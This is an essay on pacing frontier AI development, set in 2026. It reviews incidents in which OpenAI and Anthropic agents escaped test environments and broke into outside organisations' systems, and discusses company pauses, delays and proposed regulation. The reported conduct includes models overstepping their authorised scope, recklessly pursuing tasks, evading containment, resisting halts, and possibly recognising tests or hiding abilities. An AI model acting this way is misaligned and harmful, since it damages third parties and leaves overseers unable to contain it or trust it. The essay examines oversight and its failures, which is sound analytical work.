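OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in on July 21, and Anthropic then searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left them online. TechSpot attributed this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner, and quoted Anthropic's description of a "failure of operational security".

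A check that takes seconds would probably have prevented these intrusions. Before each test, a program could try to reach an outside website and cancel the test if it succeeded. This works even if two companies have misunderstood each other. Haste may not have caused the mistake, since people with plenty of time also get settings wrong. But a developer that tests whether models can break into computers has good reason to run its own check of the connection.

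The models' own part in the intrusions was harder to prevent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) found that they discounted evidence that their targets were real and pursued their task recklessly, but it found no attempt to conceal anything. Nobody yet knows how to train a model to stop reliably in such a situation, so for now developers have to depend on the connection being off.

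The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on, as was its normal practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people or organisations. The institute could have prevented this by switching off internet access, though the test might then have been less realistic. It has since stopped allowing access by default.

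Anthropic's search of its records was also less thorough than it first seemed. It covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also involved internet access. Anthropic found the missing transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, and they contained a fourth intrusion, from January. It then scanned 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious.

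The January intrusion therefore went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic found it only after a competitor's disclosure prompted a search and an outside evaluator was about to see the files. OpenAI says it learned of a comparable mistake at about the same time, on July 29, when its testing partner Irregular reported that models had reached the public internet from an environment that should have been closed. If every developer had kept its first incident quiet, the others might have had no reason to look for their own.

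### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped frontier models on its research computers from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then let the work resume case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. Sam Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause training and called it the first breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

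OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. On August 7 it told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in an upcoming model called Astra. OpenAI's rules require safeguards during development for models at that level. A significant number of Astra projects were still on hold on August 18. By then the company was rewriting those rules, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

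The pause covered only part of OpenAI's work. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and tests continued, and customers could still use the company's products. OpenAI used the time to isolate its research computers, run simulated attacks on them, and extend its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which its stronger models used tools. It also moved staff to security and alignment, and gave safety projects the first places in the new, more secure environment.

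Adler, who had by then co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) in early September that the slowdown was a good first step. But he wanted something more predictable than "ad hoc decisions to slow down", and thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

He soon turned out to be at least partly right. On September 20, another OpenAI agent escaped, the one that consulted an outside chatbot. The August work had helped in one respect, because monitors caught this agent within minutes, while the earlier ones had been getting online for weeks. But the barriers failed again. The mechanism for stopping the agent also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, until October 1.

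This time OpenAI concentrated on the barriers. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes an offline setting for frontier training, which the company then had its strongest models attack. They found ways to break out of hardened machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. Finding such holes in a planned attack is much better than learning about them from the next victim. OpenAI also says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it can now cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, though someone still has to give that order. In September the work had gone on for hours.

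The second pause is the best evidence so far that a short delay can achieve something. The engineers had a specific fault, could fix it in days, and could test whether the fix worked. Making models less inclined to break out in the first place is a much less well-defined task, and 11 days would not have been enough for it.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

On September 28, during that pause, OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent, the same trait that had driven the agents at Hugging Face. Persistence makes an agent more useful, but OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

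The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected responses from independent academics, who mostly welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that anyone debated it, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that public information didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of Oxford objected that such a choice shouldn't depend on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of Sheffield was less impressed by talk of slowing down and wanted governments to set enforceable rules.

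OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the decision set the company back by weeks, or two months at most. It is harder to say whether the newer model is safer. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed doesn't necessarily remove the underlying problem. A model can learn to stay within its authority in familiar tests and still exceed it elsewhere. Evidence that the newer model is safer would have to come from situations its training didn't cover, preferably ones chosen by an outsider.

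### Six weeks at Anthropic

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted better protection against theft of the model's weights and better alignment before it trained a stronger model, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. Amodei said no actual or suspected incident had prompted the delay.

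This delay affects a model that doesn't exist yet, and Anthropic still sells its current products. But the company had also held back finished models that year. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its filters against misuse, and had limited its employees' use of another model while it strengthened monitoring. In those passages, he didn't name the models or say how much the restrictions cost. According to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later ones.

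Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the nearest rival is three months behind, six weeks is about half the lead. The delay looks smaller compared with the speed of the field. METR had estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At that rate, a year's worth of the old progress takes six months, or about seven and a half with a six-week delay.

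How much a six-week delay reduces the danger depends on how much researchers can do in that time. In Bostrom's basic model, if the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent and safety research reduces it by 10 percent a year, six weeks lowers it to 19.8 percent. At the 70 percent a year that he imagines for a short burst of progress near the end, six weeks would lower it to 17.4 percent. That is a large benefit for such a short wait, but nobody has shown that alignment research is moving nearly that fast.

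In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project welcomed the essay but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than the American lead over China. On that view, Anthropic's delay is useful mainly if it leads to a bigger one. Weight security is a partial exception because a developer can improve it within weeks. The improvement matters even if alignment remains unsolved for decades, since someone who stole the weights would have no reason to follow Anthropic's safety rules.

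### What care cost compared with haste

The next table compares what the companies knew, what care cost them or would have cost, and what followed.

| Decision | What the company knew | Cost of care | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Some testers thought the model felt off | A short wait for a new test | OpenAI withdrew it within days |
| OpenAI ran cybersecurity tests without its monitors, July 2026 | Staff had seen agents get online in May | About a fifth more computing power for those tests, and pauses after alarms | Break-in at Hugging Face, then weeks of lost research |
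| Anthropic ran tests without checking the connection, 2026 | It believed the models were offline | Seconds for each test | Four intrusions, one unnoticed for seven months |
| OpenAI slowed training, August 2026 | Its agents had broken out, and Astra might be dangerous | Two weeks of some training, longer for the largest run | Much faster detection, but another escape |
| OpenAI paused its strongest models, September 2026 | An agent had got online again | 11 days | Offline training and a faster way to stop it |
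| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The model's behaviour fell short in tests | A missed October release | GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
| Anthropic delayed pre-training, November 2026 | Its safeguards fell short of the standard it wanted | At least six weeks | Too early to tell |

The precautions that would have prevented the first three harms were much cheaper than most of the delays in the other four rows. OpenAI could have monitored its tests in June for a small fraction of what the August pause cost it, even without counting Hugging Face's losses, the subpoena that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI in August, and the lawsuits. Precautions were cheapest before anything had gone wrong, but they were also easiest to skip then because the company had no incident to justify the expense.

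There is little direct evidence that the delays hurt either company commercially. Lotz reports that both have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage, and OpenAI wrote of great cost, but neither has publicly reported losing revenue or customers. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 percent on the day it announced its delay, which does not suggest that investors were alarmed. However, the company had been on the stock market for only 11 days, and a share price can move for many reasons in a single day. The announcement could also have reassured people who worried about an expensive accident.

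A theoretical estimate of the loss is also modest. On Gan's figures for a race between three developers, a six-week delay would reduce a company's expected payoff by about 4 percent. The actual loss could be larger if an important customer switches during the gap, or smaller if competitors slow down too, as OpenAI did that autumn. A company that isn't training can also offset part of the loss by using some of its chips to serve customers. The loss from a year's delay might not be modest, because a developer could lose its lead, and then its best staff, well before the year was over.

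### How far to trust the companies' accounts

Most of this history comes from the companies, which have reasons both to play down danger and to exaggerate it. Some observers took Anthropic's disclosure of its intrusions as a boast. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes one of the firm's analysts, Chirag Mehta, who joked that Anthropic was claiming to be better than OpenAI because it "got 3". Admitting to break-ins can make a model sound powerful, but it is a risky way to advertise because it also invites investigations and lawsuits.

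Outsiders have confirmed part of the story. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and stated that the company removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what their report says it removed. But METR itself thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder, because investigators would have to trace the behaviour back to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies deal with the cause. OpenAI has published evidence that its training rewarded some of this behaviour, but outsiders can't yet confirm how much that contributed.

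METR also reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

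That review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much more access for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed a threshold meant as an early warning that AI was speeding up AI research.

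Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists some of the same weaknesses among its limitations, including that models might have stronger hidden abilities and recognise tests more often than the company believes. So the company and its reviewers disagree less about the level of risk in July than about how much anyone could know about it. If the models were safe mainly because their abilities were limited, that reason gets weaker with every stronger model.

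A report from inside the companies suggests this may already have happened. On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at both companies no longer thought their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees believed the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe.

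Employees' fears are weaker evidence than a published test, and the most worried may be the most willing to talk to a reporter. But they know models that almost nobody else can examine, and their account fits METR's. METR judged the models of July, so its reassurance doesn't extend to the stronger ones the companies had by November. The report also makes the autumn's delays look less generous, because a company that can't control its best model gives up little by not selling it yet.

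### Harms that never happened

When a developer holds back a model, nobody sees what harm, if any, the delay prevented. Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide looked wise because the drug caused birth defects in Germany, where it was sold. No other company sold GPT-6.1 Astra, so there is no similar evidence of what its release would have done. The model might have broken into people's computers, or the delay might only have made a few million people wait for a slightly better assistant.

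OpenAI could partly answer the question by running the shelved model and its replacement through the same isolated tests and publishing how often each exceeded its authority. If the two did about equally well, the delay was either unnecessary or too short. An outside evaluator should choose some of the tasks, because OpenAI might have trained the new model to pass its own tests.

The known failures are also only some of those that have happened. OpenAI had allegedly disclosed only about a third of its incidents of lost control during testing, and Anthropic needed two searches to find all four of its own. A developer that doesn't look for failures will have fewer to report. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed the most, but this doesn't show that they are the most careless developers, or that a competitor that has disclosed little is safe.

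January will be the first chance to check whether Anthropic's own six-week delay was long enough. Outsiders will have some basis for judging this if the company then publishes what it has fixed and lets METR say whether the new safeguards meet the higher standard.

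## Shared limits on speed

Anthropic's delay binds only Anthropic, and a company that waits alone loses customers and a head start as well as time. In Gan's model of three developers, a company loses eleven times as much by waiting a month if its rivals keep going as it does if all three wait. A rule that binds every developer can therefore greatly reduce what each one loses by taking the same care.

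A developer outside a shared limit on speed could take much of the business that developers inside it give up, and those developers would soon want to leave too. A shared limit therefore needs an authority to set it, a way to see who is complying, and some way to deal with developers it doesn't cover.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies' safety policies already take rivals into account, but mostly as a reason to do less. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to weaken its safeguards in a dangerous field if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI first has to confirm the release and judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also has to announce the change and stay stricter than the rival. This policy makes some sense for misuse, because criminals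 whom OpenAI turns away could use the other model, but much less for loss of control, because OpenAI's agents are no safer when a rival's are badly contained.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used to commit the company to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models, but from October 2024 a footnote allowed it to lower the required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent measures. The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In it, Anthropic promises to delay development if it believes both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. If two developers made that promise and each thought the other was slightly ahead, neither would have to stop, even if both considered the danger severe.

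A promise to slow down whenever rivals do would be more useful, because it gives them a reason to slow down first. But each company would need to see what the others were doing, and any of them could still rewrite its policy. California's SB 53, a law in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They can change the framework as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days, so the law enforces a promise only until the company withdraws it.

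### The employees' letter and Amodei's plan

In July 2026, employees of the frontier developers asked the American government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Reece (2026) quotes a passage from their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, saying that society "may need the option to buy time". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counted 1,134 signatures when the letter came out on July 28. According to Willison, the total later reached 1,324, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

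Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes the letter as a request to prepare mechanisms for later use, which he strongly endorses. The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which helps explain why so many people could sign it, including executives whose companies were competing as hard as ever. It also did not commit any of them to a particular limit.

In his September essay, Amodei made more specific proposals. Developers would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, along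 with Elon Musk, agreed within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented and Washington called the idea a hoax.

In November, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Three deal with safety regardless of how fast development goes. Developers would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. The other two limit speed. Developers would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and they couldn't pass certain capability thresholds without better safeguards.

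Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that safety law and pacing should be kept separate. A government could require strict tests and still let a company that passes them go as fast as it likes. It could also slow every company down, without telling any of them how to build a model, to give banks, hospitals and legislators time to adjust. Someone who dislikes detailed safety rules might prefer the second approach.

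### Evaluators inside the companies

Most frontier work happens on computers that outsiders can't reach, so a developer could break a speed limit for months before anyone noticed. Amodei calls embedding evaluators in companies the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable. These evaluators would check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He notes that bank supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own employees.

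Anthropic gave six METR staff this kind of access in October 2026. Its *An update on independent evaluators* says that Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. The four organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. METR now has access to two rivals, which could help each believe that the other is keeping a promise.

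Bank supervisors, however, can order a bank to change what it does, while METR can only publish its findings and hope that somebody acts on them. Access can also make inspectors too sympathetic to the people they inspect. In 2009 the finance professor David Beim reviewed bank supervision for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and found that its examiners had often deferred to the banks. Evaluators have even more reason to defer to a developer if they depend on its goodwill for continued access.

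Leicht doubts that embedded evaluators could tell whether development was going safely if AI systems were rapidly building their successors. An evaluator who needs three weeks to understand a training method is little help if the company replaces the method every two weeks. Evaluators make a speed limit easier to enforce, but they may also need one to keep up with the work they are evaluating.

### Thresholds and computing caps

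Under a capability threshold, a regulator names a dangerous ability, such as carrying out a major cyberattack without human help, and chooses tests for it. If the tests show that a model has the ability, the developer can't release the model, or can't continue training it, until the developer shows that its safeguards are good enough. Amodei wants the government to be able to block both releases and internal work that present an unacceptable risk to the public.

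Thresholds slow a developer only when its safety work is behind, so they reward progress in safety. But they depend on tests that researchers don't fully trust. If the tests detected a dangerous model 80 percent of the time, and five dangerous models were tested, the chance of missing at least one would be 67 percent. Lifland thinks contested judgements are unavoidable given the current science of risk assessment. He still wants the government to have this power, because he trusts companies even less to weigh their own profits against the public's safety.

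Lifland would rather pace development by capping the computing power that companies use for AI research. A regulator can count chips without deciding whether a model is dangerous, and a company could use its remaining chips to serve customers. Leicht accepts that caps on inputs are easy to measure and agree on, but thinks developers could easily game them. A company might book an experiment as customer service. Better algorithms would also weaken a fixed cap. If a cap halved the computing power for research, and researchers learned to get twice as much from each chip in eight months, the company would then be back where it started.

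Leicht recommends a sequence of caps, gates and direct limits on the rate of progress. If politicians become frightened before anyone has worked out the details, he expects them to use blunter tools, such as closing a laboratory or banning new models.

### A wait before a model helps build the next one

The waiting period targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better ones, which then help build still better ones. Under Amodei's proposal, a developer that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

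During a wait, work on the next model would continue with the older tools. Suppose the next model would take 120 days to develop with the old model's help, and the new model makes the work twice as fast. Without a wait, the company needs 60 days. With a 60-day wait before it uses the new model, it does half the work in those 60 days and the other half in 30, for a total of 90, so the wait delays the next model by 30 days.

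If the new model makes research ten times as fast, the company needs only 12 days without a wait. With one, it spends 60 days on the first half of the work and 6 on the second, so the delay is 54 days. In general, a wait of W days before using a model that speeds up research by a factor of s delays the next model by

W × (1 − 1/s),

provided that the company couldn't finish the next model during the wait. The rule therefore has little effect while AI is only a modest help to researchers, and the most effect when progress threatens to run away. A regulator doesn't need to know the speed-up in advance.

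In a model by Lifland's group, a wait of 60 to 90 days starting in January 2027 would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would postpone them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. These are medians with wide uncertainty. Even the 14-day wait, if it lasted throughout the period of fastest progress, would have a larger effect than Anthropic's six-week delay in pre-training, whose effect in the same model is two or three days.

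Those projections generously assume that the wait applies to every small improvement, while Amodei's version applies only to significantly better models. If "significantly" meant 10 percent better on some agreed measure, a developer could improve its model by 9 percent eight times, roughly doubling its ability, without ever having to wait. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait.

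Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) points out that this is much shorter than the period Amodei recommends for everyone, and attributes the difference to competitive pressure. Parekh reports that Anthropic can still use the model for safety and security work during those 14 days. That exception is sensible, but someone will have to enforce its limits, since a model that finds faults in training software also improves the next training run.

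### What the White House Accord requires

The only agreement between the American government and the leading developers in 2026 deals with audits. On September 29, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks each company that trains and deploys frontier models for four layers of protection:

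- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including the risk that it breaks into computer systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The text creates no legal duty, though it acknowledges that governments may eventually turn the measures into law. Trump called the agreement morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them.

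The Accord had no dates until December 3. Each company is now supposed to have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a published timetable for its technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December requirement for an auditor by signing a contract with one.

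Much also depends on who the auditors are. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this part of the deal a giant loophole and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so she would profit from a stricter rule, but the worry is reasonable. The steamboat inspectors of 1838 had the right title, but the owners they inspected paid them.

The government has imposed binding restrictions on individual models. In 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict access to it, Fortune (2026) reported. These restrictions concerned who could use finished models and set no general limit on how fast developers could train new ones.

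| Measure | Does it bind? | Does it limit speed? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' safety policies | Partly, until the company rewrites them | Sometimes, if the company decides so |
| Embedded evaluators | By agreement with each company | No |
| White House Accord | No | No |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | No | Slightly, at one company |
| SB 53 | Yes, in California | No |
| Export controls on particular models | Yes | Temporarily, for finished models |
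| Amodei's five principles | Only if Congress passes them | Yes |

### China and the size of the lead

An American law would not cover Chinese developers, who Amodei estimates are at most 6 to 12 months behind. If Lifland's projection is right and China didn't slow down, a 60-to-90-day wait would use up between about 30 and 80 percent of that lead by the time AI could do nearly all white-collar work. That loss would be significant, but smaller to the extent that Chinese developers copy American models, because slower American progress would also leave them less to copy.

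Amodei would protect the American lead over China by restricting China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has other ways to hold China back and can take reasonable precautions. Leicht thinks American politicians have stopped treating China as a sufficient reason to avoid regulating AI. But chip controls can only lengthen the lead, and Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as he could without losing to China.

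The two governments have begun to talk. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that it found no such agreement in the written statements released afterwards.

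None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. An incident channel could still be useful, because a government that learns of an escaped agent early is less likely to mistake it for an attack. A speed limit would need much more, including a way to count the other side's chips and see what the chips are being used for. For such reasons, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* expresses more hope for domestic rules than for international ones, though it adds that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation. A country that has learned to verify a limit on its own companies would have a tested method to offer a rival.

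### Regulatory capture and competition law

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that leading companies want rules that burden their competitors more than themselves. It deserves to be taken seriously, because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can easily pay for risk assessments that would ruin a start-up, and in some of the models of racing, developers would profit if a government slowed them all down.

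The plan's details only partly fit the charge. Start-ups far from the frontier would be exempt. A waiting period also affects the leader first, because the leader trains the models that advance the frontier, and followers can use the time to catch up. Amodei opposes a federal law that would stop states from going further, and says that obeying AI regulation should not protect a company from being sued. A company trying to shield itself would normally want both protections. But the plan does make it harder for a newcomer that reaches the frontier to overtake the leaders, so an agency should set the thresholds and publish its reasons, and the companies should give evidence but not vote.

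Developers who slow down together without a law providing for it may violate American competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back products. The September lawsuit against four developers alleges that they made such an agreement. Even a public offer to wait if others do could look like an invitation to collude. Amodei acknowledges in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

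The government could give that support without waiting for a new regulator. During the Covid pandemic, it used the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers coordinate under official supervision and to give them a defence against antitrust claims. A similar arrangement for AI could allow a joint delay for a stated safety purpose and bar any discussion of prices. The meetings that the Accord provides for could start with how to test models, because agreeing on that carries less legal risk than agreeing on when to release them.

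### Concentrated power

A government that can stop any frontier model has great power over the economy and over what people can say and learn. It could delay the models of companies that criticise it, or keep the most capable systems for its own military and intelligence services. Limits that only a few companies can meet would also leave those companies in control of the technology.

Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. A law could go further by giving companies a right of appeal, making the agency publish its reasons, and applying the same limits to the government's own projects. The government can intervene without such a law, as it did in 2026 when it used export controls to hold back models. Racing can also concentrate power, if the first developer to automate its research gets far ahead of everyone else. Leicht adds that a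 government is most likely to take over the industry after AI has advanced too fast for it to keep up, so people who fear nationalisation have some reason to accept a modest limit early.

These safeguards depend on courts and legislatures that function well, and a secret military exemption could defeat most of them. The objection is therefore much stronger against a permanent licensing system than against a fixed-length waiting period, which leaves officials few decisions to abuse.

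### Too weak or too late

Lifland thinks the proposals are helpful but far too small for the danger he expects, because they would add five months to a process that he thinks needs many extra years. People have also agreed to much less than they have proposed. Basu (2026) summed up the White House's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

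Timing may be the more serious problem. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. Leicht warns that passing a bill can take longer than a generation of models, and that a lot could go wrong in 2027 between two quarterly reports. If Congress needs 18 months to pass a law and a new generation arrives every six months, the law will first apply to models three generations newer than those its drafters knew.

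A legislature can partly avoid this problem by writing the rule in terms that don't go out of date, such as a wait after any significant advance, and letting an agency adjust the length of the wait. It can also fund inspectors and ways of monitoring chips before it decides on a limit, as the employees' letter asked. Small limits are also useful as practice. If developers and evaluators find during a 14-day wait that they can't tell safety research from capabilities research, they can fix the definition before anything important depends on it.

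### Reforming institutions first

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan would have governments focus on reforming institutions rather than on shared limits on speed, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they describe AI as transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence, and they see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones.

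Narayanan had explained part of the reasoning in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. An AI system that books travel or handles claims has to cope with countless unusual cases, and he argued that it will often have to learn them by working inside real organisations, which takes time however clever the model is. Cotra asked whether future models might transfer what they learn from fields where data is easy to collect. If they can, this natural speed limit will be weaker than Narayanan expects.

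Resilience has a great advantage over a speed limit because it works without anyone's agreement. A bank that no longer accepts a voice on the telephone as proof of identity is safer from every voice-cloning model, including Chinese models and those whose weights are already public. More job-training places help displaced workers, whichever company's model replaced them. Neither measure gives a government power to decide who may build AI, and both are worth having even if AI progress slows by itself.

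The approach offers less protection against loss of control. Hospitals and insurers may take years to reorganise around a new model, but an AI developer is already organised to use it and can put it to work on research the same day. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not have to wait for society to adopt them. Better security at the company would have helped keep them out, but it would not have stopped them from trying.

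Resilience and pacing also depend on each other more than their supporters tend to admit. Software companies can repair weaknesses before criminals exploit them only if they learn early enough what a new model can do. A wait that applies only to AI research doesn't give them that time. They would benefit more from a fixed interval between being told what a model can do and the model going on sale.
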